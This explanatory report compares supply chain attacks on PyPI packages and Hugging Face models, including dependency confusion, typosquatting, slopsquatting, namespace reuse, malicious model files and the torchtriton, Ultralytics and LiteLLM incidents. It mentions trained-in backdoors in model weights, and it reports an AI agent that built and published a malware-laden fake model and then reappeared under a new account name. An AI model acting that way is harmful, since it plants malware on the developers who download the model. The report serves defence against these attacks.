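# Dependency hijacking, malicious pretrained models and machine-learning packages: how far the same attacks and defences apply

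## How packages and pretrained models reach their users

Most software contains a good deal of code that its developers did not write. They take it from open-source packages, which are bundles of reusable code that anyone may download, and they usually let a program do the downloading. In a software supply chain attack, an attacker exploits this habit by putting malicious code into a component, so that everyone who installs the component, or something that needs it, receives the malicious code too. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) recounts that the security specialist Elias Levy predicted such attacks in 2003, and it examines 174 malicious packages that had been used in real attacks by the end of 2019.

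Developers who work with machine learning install packages as other developers do, but many also download pretrained models. A pretrained model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that someone else's training run produced, so users who download one don't have to repeat that training. They usually get it from a model hub, a site that hosts models for download. The best-known hub is Hugging Face. The delivery of models differs from that of packages more than the similarity between hubs and package sites suggests. How far the experience with malicious packages carries over to models depends on the details of that delivery.

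### Installing the library

A developer who wants to run Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, first needs a library that can run it, such as transformers, which Hugging Face maintains. The developer installs it with the command `pip install transformers`. The program pip is a package manager, which chooses, downloads and installs packages. It fetches them from a package registry, a public server that stores them. For Python this is normally PyPI, the Python Package Index; JavaScript developers use npm in the same way.

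A project on PyPI has a name and a series of releases, each with a version number. With few exceptions, any account holder can claim an unused name. After that, only accounts with rights to the project can add releases. A release consists of one or more files, each of which is either a wheel, which pip unpacks into place, or a source distribution, which pip first has to build on the user's machine.

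The command installs many packages besides the one it names. The transformers library has dependencies, which are other packages it needs to work. For example, huggingface_hub downloads models, and safetensors reads a common format for weights. Those packages have their own dependencies, which are transitive dependencies from the developer's point of view. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of direct and transitive dependencies in a project at dozens or hundreds, too many for any one user to review carefully.

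pip's *Dependency Resolution* explains how pip chooses versions, using an imaginary package called tea. pip starts with the most recent version of tea and reads its list of dependencies. It then takes the most recent version of spoon, followed by the most recent version of cup. If that cup conflicts with the chosen spoon, pip tries an older one, and in the sample run it downloads eleven versions of cup one after another. Whoever writes a dependency list can narrow this search. The condition `==3.13` admits only that version, while `>=3.13` also admits everything later. Under an open-ended condition, pip can select a release uploaded an hour ago, so the same command can install different code from one day to the next.

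A lock file removes that variation by recording the exact version of every package in the set, including transitive dependencies. With a lock file, pip selects versions once, during development, and later installations use the same ones. This also makes the lock file a defence.

According to pip's *More on Dependency Resolution*, a name and a version together identify a candidate for installation. This matters for security because the identifier does not include the publisher, so two packages with the same name and version have the same identifier even if they come from different registries.

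### Loading the model

Once the library is installed, the developer writes a line of Python that calls the function `from_pretrained` with the text `Qwen/Qwen3.8-27B`. This text is the address of a Hugging Face repository, which is a folder of files with a recorded history. The part before the slash names the owner, a person or an organisation, and the part after it names the model.

Hugging Face keeps these histories with Git, the version control system programmers use for source code. Every change to the files creates a commit, a fixed snapshot with a long identifier. A branch is a name that points to the latest commit in a line of work and moves when somebody adds another. Users can specify either a commit or a branch as the revision, the state of the repository they want. If they don't specify one, the library fetches whatever the default branch, `main`, contains at that moment.

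The library downloads the files at one revision from one owner's repository, without comparing version numbers or searching for the newest compatible model as pip does for packages. Leaving out the revision still has much the same effect as leaving out a package's version. If the owner, or someone with access to the owner's account, changes `main`, the next fresh download includes the change.

Users receive a pretrained model as a checkpoint, a saved set of files that holds the model's weights and usually more. A configuration file describes the network's structure, and tokenizer files control how text is converted to numbers. Many language models also come with a chat template, which arranges a conversation into the layout used in training. The weights come in several formats. Safetensors files contain only numbers and descriptive data, whereas files in pickle, Python's general format for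 saving objects, can call functions when loaded. GGUF, a format for programs that run models locally, can combine weights, settings and chat template in one file. Some repositories also include Python files, known as repository code, which the library runs if the user allows it.

Most model repositories have no dependencies of the kind pip installs. Adapters are an exception. An adapter is a small set of weights that modifies a larger model. Its configuration names that model, which the loading library can also fetch.

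Hugging Face users can learn something from the owner's name that they cannot learn from a PyPI name, but they still have to know which owner to trust, and often that is not the organisation that trained the model. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* listing showed about 117,000 downloads for the Chinese company DeepSeek's repository for V4.1 Flash and 1.38 million for a GGUF version from ISTA-DASLab, an academic group. In a spring review of its own platform, Hugging Face (2026) found that developers unaffiliated with a company or institution accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025. Many of them convert or adapt other people's models and redistribute the result.

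### One program, two supply chains

By the time the model produces its first output, the developer has relied on both PyPI and Hugging Face. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) accordingly includes third-party libraries and inference engines, the programs that run models, in the AI supply chain, along with model providers and registries. The paper reports a survey of 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who reuse them in software on GitHub.

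Developers load pretrained models through packages from PyPI, which contact the hub, select the revision, read the weights and enforce the user's decision about whether to run code from the model's repository. An attacker who gets code into one of those packages can therefore interfere with every model the developer loads, even if the model's files are clean. A malicious model, by contrast, reaches only the people who load it, and what it can do to them depends partly on the library they use.

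Reports of attacks on "the AI supply chain" therefore need to be sorted by whether the attack used a package or a model file. A malicious package that imitates a machine-learning library is a package attack aimed at machine-learning developers. It is evidence that attackers want to reach these developers, but not evidence about model files.

### The size of PyPI and Hugging Face

PyPI had over 700,000 projects and more than a million users in January 2026, according to *Dispatch from PyPI Land* (Maria, 2026), by the registry's support specialist. The number of projects was probably near 737,000 by March, since *PyPI stats 2026* (piwheels, 2026), from a service that builds Python packages for the Raspberry Pi computer, lists 216,019 packages as 29.3% of the total. PyPI (2025) reported 2.56 trillion requests for 2025, or 81,000 a second, and more than 130,000 new projects.

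Hugging Face listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026, roughly four times the number of projects on PyPI, and it is growing faster. Its public model repositories rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to figures from Hugging Face's summer review reported by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). That is about 76,000 a month, compared with about 11,000 new projects a month on PyPI in 2025.

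These totals are not directly comparable, since many repositories hold conversions or slight variants of the same model, and most have hardly any users. In the summer figures, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. The spring review found that only about half of models had fewer than 200 downloads. A few months of growth cannot explain so large a gap, so the share of models with few downloads is uncertain. There is less doubt that a small number of models dominate, since the spring review attributed 49.6% of downloads to 200 models. Download counts can also overstate how many people use small models, because automated systems inflate them. Even so, downloads are concentrated enough that an attacker's new model repository will have almost no audience unless the attacker gives it a name similar to a popular model's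 or gains access to that model's genuine account.

### Two senses of dependency hijacking

In the narrow sense, dependency hijacking means that the package manager picks the wrong package even though the developer asked for the right name. The attacker exploits the rules that determine which version the package manager takes and from which registry. The standard case is dependency confusion, in which a public package displaces a private one of the same name. This sense fits models badly, because the call that loads a model involves little selection of this kind.

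From here on, this report uses "dependency hijacking" in the broad sense, to mean any way of delivering attacker-controlled code in place of, or inside, a component that others install or load on trust. Examples include a release from a stolen maintainer account and a model checkpoint that runs code when loaded.

Published taxonomies show that the narrow sense covers only a small part of the problem. Ohm and colleagues studied malicious packages distributed through npm, PyPI and RubyGems (the Ruby registry) between November 2015 and November 2019. They drew two attack trees, diagrams that place the attacker's goal at the root and alternative ways of reaching it on the branches. In the delivery tree, the attacker either submits a new package, which users then have to find, or infects an existing one through its source code, its build process or the registry. The execution tree shows whether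 the code runs during tests, on installation or while the victim's program is running, and whether it runs always or only under certain conditions. Separating delivery from execution is useful for models too, since a harmful file may sit on a disk for months without effect. The collection is incomplete because registries usually delete malicious packages, and the team had to recover the code from mirrors and archives. The trees also leave out any attack that nobody had yet observed or described.

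Ladisa and colleagues started from the delivery tree, which had 19 attack vectors, and enlarged it to 107. They reviewed 183 scientific works as well as blog posts and incident reports, linked the vectors to 94 real attacks or vulnerabilities, and listed 33 safeguards. A follow-up, *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023), has 117 vectors. The tree covers software only, but most of its main branches have a recognisable counterpart for models:

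| Branch of the tree | With a package | Nearest counterpart with a model |
|---|---|---|
| New malicious package | Publish and promote a project under a name of its own | Publish and promote a new model repository |
| Name confusion | Use a name close to a genuine one, such as "dajngo" for "django" | Use an owner or model name close to a genuine one |
| Injection into the sources | Add code to the genuine project's codebase | Alter the training data, training code or repository code |
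| Injection during the build | Tamper with the system that turns source code into a package | Tamper with the training run or with the conversion of the weights |
| Malicious distribution | Take over a publishing account, tamper with a mirror, or abuse the package manager's selection rules | Take over an owner's account or tamper with a mirror |

Dependency hijacking in the narrow sense is one entry in the last row, the abuse of selection rules, and the only one there without a close counterpart for models.

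The tree held up fairly well when Ladisa and colleagues tested it on 17 specialists. When the specialists assigned attack vectors to the main branches, they agreed with the tree in 234 of 311 cases, and 12 of the 17 considered it complete. In a parallel survey of 134 software developers, between 64% and 90% had heard of each main type of attack, but for every type except the new malicious package, most did not know whether they had any protection against it.

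Models also fit poorly with the root of the taxonomy, which is the attacker's goal of delivering malicious code. Ladisa and colleagues use "malicious code" broadly, to include changes such as removing an authorisation check, but they still mean changes to software. A model's weights can hold a trained-in backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that appears on a chosen trigger, without containing any instructions for the computer to run.

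### What the comparison turns on

Whether a given attack or defence carries over depends on five questions.

- **How does a request lead to a particular component?** pip applies rules to a name, whereas `from_pretrained` goes to a stated owner, so a wrong model usually means that a person, or a source which that person trusted, supplied the wrong address.
- **Who can publish?** On both platforms a stranger can add something new, and only accounts with the right permissions can change what already exists.
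- **When does code run?** A package can run code on installation or when a program imports it. For a model the usual moment is loading, and the file format and the library's settings determine whether any code runs at all.
- **What do later users inherit?** pip installs a dependency as a separate package, which its maintainers can update or withdraw. A model that somebody has fine-tuned from another contains an altered copy of the original weights, and a correction to the original does not reach it.
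- **What can detect or stop an attack?** A scanner, a tool that inspects a component before use, can look for suspicious instructions in a package or a pickle file, but weights offer it only numbers. Fixing the exact version works for both, through a lock file for packages and a commit identifier for models, though it protects only users who fixed a clean version to begin with.

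## How a name can lead to the wrong package or model

Anyone can publish on PyPI or Hugging Face, so an attacker may be able to reach the users of a package or model by publishing something under a name that a program or a person will request, without breaking into the maintainers' accounts. Sometimes the developer gives the right name and the package manager fetches the wrong package. More often the name is wrong, because the developer mistyped it, copied it from a bad source or got it from a language model that made it up.

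### Two registries and one name

Many companies write packages for internal use and keep them on a private registry, which works like PyPI but is open only to employees. Their software also needs public packages, so they set up the package manager to search both registries.

The security researcher Alex Birsan noticed the weakness in this arrangement while reading a public file from PayPal. According to Bram.us' *Dependency Confusion* (2021), a summary of Birsan's disclosure, the file listed the packages that a JavaScript project needed, including some that were not on npm because PayPal had written them and kept them private. Birsan wondered which package a company's systems would install if someone published another package with the same name there.

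The pip setting `--extra-index-url` adds a second registry. As Willison (2021) pointed out in *10th February 2021*, pip then looks in both registries and installs the package with the highest version number. Suppose a company uses this setting and keeps version 1.4.0 of a package called acme-billing on its private registry, and a stranger publishes acme-billing 9.0.0 on PyPI. When a developer at the company runs `pip install acme-billing`, pip installs 9.0.0, just as it would install the newer of two genuine releases. The company is now running a stranger's code, even though the developer typed the right name.

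This attack works only if the attacker knows the name of an internal package, nobody has taken that name on the public registry, and the company's package manager searches both registries without preferring the private one. Needing to know the name is less of an obstacle than it may seem, because a file like PayPal's reveals such names.

Birsan reported running code inside more than 35 companies. Malwarebytes' *Researcher's audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021) lists Microsoft, Apple, Netflix, Tesla and Uber among them. Willison says Birsan earned over $130,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report security flaws.

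CNCF TAG Security's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, an entry in a catalogue of supply chain attacks, attributes the problem to how companies had configured their package managers. The method did not depend on a bug in pip that a patch could remove. One remedy the entry gives for pip is to use `--index-url`, which replaces the default registry, instead of `--extra-index-url`, which adds to it. The Hacker News' *PyTorch Machine Learning Framework Compromised with Malicious Dependency* (2023) reports that npm and several other package managers now put private versions first. pip did not make this change, and almost two years after Birsan's disclosure this affected PyTorch, one of the main machine-learning libraries.

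### The torchtriton package

PyTorch is a library for building and running neural networks, and many pretrained models need it. Besides stable releases, its developers publish nightly builds, which contain the latest changes. In 2022 they distributed these builds from their own registry, along with a dependency called torchtriton, but they had not registered that name on PyPI.

In December 2022, somebody outside PyTorch published a package named torchtriton. According to the notice that PyTorch (2022) published on New Year's Eve, everyone who used pip to install the nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December received this package, which ran a malicious program. Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) records that the program collected system information and files and sent them to an outside server. The package's creator later denied any malicious intent and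 claimed to have deleted the data, but the people affected had no way to check this.

PyTorch told users to uninstall the affected packages and empty pip's cache, where a copy might remain. Its developers also removed torchtriton as a dependency and renamed it, according to the incident's entry in AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities.

Accounts of the case differ on why pip chose the package from PyPI. Sophos' *PyTorch machine learning toolkit pwned from Christmas to New Year* quotes the PyTorch team's explanation that PyPI "takes precedence" over the nightly registry. Willison's description is more exact, because pip has no fixed order of registries and takes the highest version it finds in any of them. To prevent such attacks, a company therefore has to consider every registry on pip's list, not only PyPI.

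The attack involved no model files. It reached people because they used PyTorch, whatever models they ran.

### Why models escape dependency confusion

This kind of mistake is unlikely with models, because a request specifies one owner's repository and the library does not compare version numbers. If a stranger uploads a model called Qwen3.8-27B with a higher version number, it gets a separate address under a different owner, and existing scripts will never request it. Dependency confusion in the strict sense therefore has no counterpart on the hub.

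The closest equivalent to dependency confusion for models involves a missing local folder. The function `from_pretrained` accepts either a local folder path or a hub address, and if it finds no folder at the given path, it treats the text as an address. If a team's private model folder is missing and its path has the form `owner/name`, the library may request a public repository instead. This can happen only when the private model is absent, whereas Birsan's packages displaced private packages that were present and working. Developers can prevent this mistake with a setting that restricts the library to local files.

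### Addresses whose owners have left

The owner's name in a model's address identifies the model's publisher only as long as the name belongs to the same owner. In 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that a name can pass to a different owner. It called the problem model namespace reuse. A namespace is the part of the address that belongs to one owner.

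Unit 42 found that when a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the account's name. If a laboratory publishes a model at `oldlab/summariser` and later deletes its account, someone else can register `oldlab` and create a repository called `summariser`. Every script that still uses the old address will then download whatever the new owner puts there.

A transferred model carries a similar risk. If oldlab transfers its model to another organisation before closing, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old address to the new one, so old scripts keep working and their users have no reason to update them. If someone else then takes the name oldlab and recreates the repository, the redirect stops and those scripts request the new owner's files instead. The security company Legit Security described this danger for renamed accounts in 2023 and called it "AI jacking".

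The problem also affected people who did not download from Hugging Face directly. Google and Microsoft run catalogues from which their cloud customers can start models, and SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* reports that both catalogues included Hugging Face models whose original owners had gone. Customers who picked one of these models were relying on Google or Microsoft to have checked its address. After Unit 42 informed all three companies, Google began checking its catalogue daily for such models. Unit 42 warned that anyone who fetches models by name alone was still exposed.

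Of the attacks on models, this one is closest to Birsan's in its effect on the developer, who gives exactly the right address and still receives a stranger's files. The cause is different, because the name has only one holder at a time and the holder has changed. Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms* quotes Garrett Calpouzos, a researcher at the software security company Sonatype, who called it "repo-jacking by another name". Repo-jacking is the takeover of an abandoned repository address, which attackers already knew from ordinary software. Calpouzos noted that some package platforms respond with security-holding packages, which are placeholders that stop strangers from taking a sensitive name. A hub could do the same by never releasing a name that once held a popular model.

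Unit 42 and Legit Security described what an attacker could do, not an attack that had harmed anyone. The technique works only on models whose owners have left but whose addresses people still use. Users can protect themselves by keeping a checked copy of the model on their own servers, as Hackread recommends, or by requesting a specific commit.

### Mistyped and invented package names

In typosquatting, the attacker registers a name that people may mistake for a known one. Like most attacks on names, this requires no second registry or abandoned account. *Typosquatting in package managers* (Nesbitt, 2025) gives the example of a developer who types `reqeusts` instead of `requests`. If someone has registered the misspelling, pip installs that person's code.

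In 2016, for a bachelor's thesis, Nikolai Tschacher measured how well this works by uploading packages with slightly misspelled names, known as typosquats, to PyPI, npm and RubyGems. According to Nesbitt, the code ran on more than 17,000 machines, with administrator rights on half of them. Criminals have kept using the method. *TypoSmart* (2025), a paper on detecting such names, cites a campaign that imitated popular JavaScript packages with more than 250 typosquats. It also cites earlier research in which a single typosquat drew hundreds of downloads.

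Language models are a new source of wrong names because they sometimes recommend packages that do not exist when asked for help with a programming task. An attacker can then register the made-up name, which security researchers call slopsquatting. Models tend to produce the same plausible names repeatedly, so the attacker has less need to guess than a typosquatter, who must predict which mistakes people will make.

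In a test published in 2024, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security examined whether anyone would install such a package. Language models repeatedly gave users the command `pip install huggingface-cli`. The name was a natural guess because Hugging Face did offer a command-line tool called huggingface-cli, but the tool came with the package huggingface_hub, and nobody had registered huggingface-cli on PyPI. Lanyado registered it and uploaded an empty package, which recorded more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of these may have come from automated systems that copy or inspect everything on PyPI. The installation instructions for an Alibaba research project also included the package, which is better evidence that the name had misled people.

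Newer models still make such mistakes. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five leading models and found 104 package names that all five had invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These shared names are especially useful to an attacker, because a package registered under just one of them can reach users of several companies' assistants.

Attackers can register only some of these names. When the security company Socket reviewed an earlier list of 18 npm names, it found 12 that a stranger could register. Of the others, one was already in use as a package and another was a security-holding placeholder, so the paper dropped both from its count. The remaining four began with `@ember/`, a prefix that belongs to the organisation behind the Ember web framework. Programmers who use Ember do write names of this form in their code, but they refer to modules inside Ember's main package,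 and the models wrongly presented them as packages to install separately. Only Ember can publish under its prefix, so trying to install these four produces an error message rather than an attacker's package.

Every Hugging Face address has an owner's prefix, so hub users get some of the same protection. If a language model recommends a nonexistent model under the real owner Qwen, the download fails. The danger is greater if the language model also invents the owner, because a stranger may be able to register that name. Researchers have begun to study invented repository names too, for instance in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), but most published measurements of how often language models invent names cover packages.

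### Look-alike models

Typos are probably less dangerous for models than for packages, because model names are long and full of numbers and developers tend to copy them from a web page. The greater difficulty is telling whether a correctly copied address belongs to someone trustworthy.

A name that differs slightly from a popular one is a warning sign for a package but normal for a model. Someone who converts Qwen3.8-27B to the GGUF format, for example, will usually keep the original name and add "GGUF", as thousands of honest developers do. For this reason, *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of how people name pretrained models, concluded that detectors built for package names would catch some typosquats on a model hub but miss those that imitate ordinary variants. At the time, the study could not cite any typosquatting incident involving a model.

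Two years later, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Typo Squatting Threats in the Hugging Face Ecosystem*, searched for such cases systematically. They compared the names of 1,020,755 models with those of the 100 most downloaded and identified 1,574 as potentially malicious squatting models. They also examined datasets and organisations:

| | Examined | Suspected of squatting | With stronger signs of bad intent |
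|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,020,755 | 1,574 | 10.4% |
| Datasets | 219,812 | 625 | 42.2%, estimated from a sample |
| Organisations | 127,011 | 302 | 4.8% |

The figure of 1,574 is therefore a count of suspicious names, not attacks. If the 10.4% applies to all of them, about 164 models had suspicious or harmful features, out of more than a million. The 10.4% share is low, as one would expect on a site where honest variants have similar names. But the search covered only imitations of the 100 most popular models, and comparing names cannot find a fake whose name does not resemble that of a real model. Li and colleagues reported the suspicious repositories to Hugging Face.

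An attacker can also imitate a model's owner instead of the model itself. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes organisations on Hugging Face whose names resembled or exactly matched those of well-known companies. An exact match is possible when the real company has not yet registered. 5stars217 (2024), a researcher who used malicious models in bug bounty work and simulated attacks, calls this kind of imitation "organization confusion" in *Practicalities of Malicious Models* and considers it the main reason malicious models are a practical method of attack. Unlike dependency confusion, it misleads the company's engineers rather than a program.

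*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) explains that an organisation can verify its identity on Hugging Face by showing that it controls the associated web domain. This helps people who check the organisation's page before downloading, but not those who paste a line of code from a tutorial, because a model's address doesn't show whether its owner is verified.

### The fake models of 2026

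On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) calls this typosquatting, though nobody could have reached the repository by mistyping "openai". The attacker relied on people finding the repository and mistaking it for OpenAI's. Its description copied OpenAI's almost exactly and linked to OpenAI's documentation. Unlike the original, it told users to run a script, which on Windows installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

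The repository topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer judged these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names made of either a first and last name plus three digits or an adjective and a noun plus four digits. The download count also looks unnatural, at more than 13,000 an hour and about twice the total that Hugging Face showed in late October for DeepSeek's own V4.1 Flash repository.

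Inflated popularity numbers make a fake model look trustworthy and can push it up the list of trending models, so even an attacker's new repository can reach people who have never heard of it.

HiddenLayer also found six repositories with nearly the same malicious script under another account, anthfu. They had names such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-APEX-GGUF, which a user could easily mistake for ordinary copies or conversions. One of the campaign's web domains had also distributed malware that contacted a server known from an npm typosquatting attack, so HiddenLayer thought the two campaigns might be linked. If so, the same people were imitating packages and models at the same time.

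In October, the company Pluto Security reported a second large case, in which seven Hugging Face accounts had published 31 malicious repositories. The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2, an older family of Alibaba models, but the most popular one, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Antipov (2026) describes Pluto's findings for the Russian security site SecurityLab in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. The campaign began in September and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors. Anyone who loaded one of the fakes and allowed repository code to run could end up with a hidden program mining cryptocurrency for the attacker, and some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

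Smaller cases show how little effort an attacker needs to put into the name. In March, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) described a separate fake Qwen2 whose address, LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model, looked nothing like Qwen's. In November, the security company JFrog found a fake called llama-3.2-1b-tuned, which sounds like one of the many adapted versions of Meta's Llama models. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent running on GPT-5.4 had built the fake and published it from a new account. Five hours later, the same account had a new name and another fake.

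### How many people the fakes reached

Reports of these incidents usually lead with download counts, which are a poor measure of harm because one machine can request a file many times and a downloaded file may never be run. The count for the fake OpenAI model probably reflects the attacker's efforts to inflate it more than the number of victims. HiddenLayer did not estimate how many computers the malware had infected.

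The fake Qwen2 models had over 32,000 downloads, including 28,412 for qwen2-tiny by 28 October. Pluto warned that the download count was not the number of infected servers, but it had evidence that the malware had run on real machines. The attacker's main cryptocurrency wallet had received about $5,000, and the researchers saw nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened.

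Lower download counts require the same caution. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. The title equates downloads with victims, but some people may have downloaded a file twice or never opened it. The scan may also have missed malicious models that it could not recognise. The fake Qwen2 model from March had 108 downloads in three days, and JFrog found no sign that the November fake had reached any real victim.

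### What the hubs did

Hugging Face removed or disabled the repositories after researchers reported them, sometimes within hours. It took down all 13 repositories in the JFrog case on the day the first fake appeared. But removal does little to stop an attacker from starting again. After complaints about the first fake Qwen2 models, Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope deleted the accounts involved, but the attacker published 19 new repositories within days. When Antipov's article appeared, Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny, but a copy from another account was still available.

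Copies can also survive on other sites. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five of the models that Düzgün found. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, checked Ollama, another site that distributes models, and found that it still offered one of the malicious files as timdedid/qwen3-1.7b-cyber, with 173 downloads. The owner's name was suspicious because malicious repositories on Hugging Face had the same one. The file's SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, matched that of a malicious file Düzgün had analysed, which confirmed that the two were identical. Cornelißen also noted that anyone who had already downloaded one of the models still had the file on their computer.

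## How attackers publish through a genuine project

An attacker who can publish as a genuine project reaches everyone who installs its newest version, including people who typed the right name and checked it, while an attacker who imitates the project reaches only people who pick the wrong name. Most malware on PyPI arrives in new projects, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* on two attacks in March 2026, but in those two attacks the attackers added malicious code to packages that were already widely used.

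### What an attacker needs in order to publish

Few large projects upload their releases by hand. Many keep their source code on GitHub and use GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts called workflows. A workflow can test the code, build the package and send it to PyPI. The workflow must prove that it may publish under the project's name before PyPI accepts the package.

Publishers can prove their identity to PyPI with an API token, a long string that replaces a password. A token works until somebody revokes it, so a thief can use it months after stealing it. The thief also avoids the two-factor authentication that PyPI has required of publishers since the beginning of 2024, because tokens are meant for scripts, which can't confirm a login on a second device.

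PyPI recommends a newer method, Trusted Publishing. The project's maintainers tell PyPI which workflow may publish its releases, and PyPI gives that workflow a token that soon expires, so there is no lasting PyPI token to steal. However, PyPI accepts whatever the workflow produces, so an attacker who can change what the workflow builds can publish without holding a PyPI token.

### Ultralytics, December 2024

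Between 4 and 7 December 2024, attackers used a corrupted build and a stolen token to publish four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular Python library for image-recognition models. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, found that these versions installed a cryptocurrency miner on victims' machines.

The first two versions came from the project's own workflow. Ultralytics used Trusted Publishing, which gave PyPI signed records of how these releases had reached it. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the records ruled out a stolen API token, so the malicious code was either already in the source repository or added during the build. Investigators later found that the attacker had tampered with a cache of files that GitHub Actions stores to reuse in later builds.

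Removing a malicious release does not fix the system that built it. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the malicious version 8.3.41 was available for about 12 hours. Three and a half hours after it was removed, version 8.3.42 was released, also with malicious code, and stayed on PyPI for an hour.

On 7 December the attacker uploaded two more versions directly, using a PyPI API token that the workflow could still read. According to PyPI, the token may have dated from before the project adopted Trusted Publishing. Nobody had revoked it, since a project can use tokens and Trusted Publishing at the same time. These uploads stood out because they had no signed statement of origin and matched no activity in the source repository. Even so, the first remained available for about eight hours.

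### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call more than 100 language models through a single interface. Companies also run it as a shared server that stores their keys for paid services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Anyone who breaks into that server may get all the keys. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports that 36% of cloud environments contain LiteLLM.

The March attack started with Trivy, Aqua Security's tool for checking software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build workflow, and a group known as TeamPCP had already compromised it. A tool that runs inside a workflow may be able to read the credentials available there, and the attackers used Trivy to obtain an API token that let them publish LiteLLM on PyPI.

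On 24 March they uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's official release workflow. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that nobody had tampered with the source code on GitHub, so a user who inspected it would have found nothing wrong. The malicious versions collected passwords, cloud credentials and other keys. PyPI points out that attackers can use such credentials to get into other projects and repeat the process.

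Trend Micro concluded that TeamPCP's campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure and reached LiteLLM through tools that developers of all kinds use. The group had also attacked tools from the security company Checkmarx, and its campaign extended to npm and to Docker Hub, a registry of ready-to-run software. LiteLLM was still valuable to the attackers because of the keys it stores.

Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes, and Wiz's approximate times, 8:30 to 11:25, make it nearly three hours. PyPI's figure is the most reliable because PyPI received the uploads and quarantined them. The scripts on LiteLLM's page for finding affected installations search from 8:00, well before the start time LiteLLM gives. Somebody who installed LiteLLM at 9:30 could have read LiteLLM's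 stated times and wrongly concluded that they were safe.

### How many installations took the newest version

The two malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads while they were available. PyPI used this figure to estimate how many LiteLLM installations were unpinned, meaning they accepted the newest version instead of specifying an exact one.

People and automated systems install LiteLLM about 15 to 20 million times a week, which averages out to roughly 1,700 installs a minute. The calculation is then short:

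- 152 minutes × 1,700 installs a minute ≈ 258,000 installs
- 119,000 malicious downloads ÷ 258,000 installs ≈ 46%

Installations pinned to an older version would have kept fetching that version during the attack, so most of the malicious downloads must have come from unpinned installations. PyPI puts the unpinned share of installations at 40–50%. That range is roughly as wide as the uncertainty about weekly installs implies, since 20 million a week would give 39% and 15 million would give 53%.

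The estimate assumes that LiteLLM's installs are spread evenly over the week. The attack happened on a Tuesday, during the European morning and the American night, when the rate may have been above or below average. Some downloads also come from mirrors, which copy new releases whether or not anyone wants to run them. The estimate is therefore rough, but even if it is off by a few hundred installs a minute, a large share of LiteLLM's users would still be unprotected.

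Many of those users may never have chosen to install LiteLLM. Some AI agent frameworks install it as a dependency without fixing the version. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a bundle containing the server and everything it needs to run, was not affected because the maintainers had fixed the versions of the packages inside it.

PyPI received its first report of the malware 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. If downloads came at a steady pace, there had been about 62,000 by then. PyPI quarantined the release 1 hour and 12 minutes later, by which time 13 users had reported it. The same campaign also hit telnyx, another PyPI package. Reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine, but only after the malicious release had been available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. Because so many systems fetch new versions immediately, even a response within hours comes too late for most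 of the people exposed, so PyPI now advises users to wait a few days before installing a new release.

### LiteLLM in October 2026

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after the March attack. The changes included a separate repository for releases, Trusted Publishing and signed Docker images, according to a post on the Korean PyTorch forum (Park, 2026, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*). All of these were in place when an attacker published a malicious version in October.

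The cause was a mistake that LiteLLM had made in May and only partly corrected. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, reports that on 27 May a configuration file containing a secret master key ended up in one of the company's public GitHub repositories. The key opened an experimental LiteLLM tool for running AI agents. The team soon noticed, removed the file and identified the exposed keys it had to revoke, but it did not revoke the master key.

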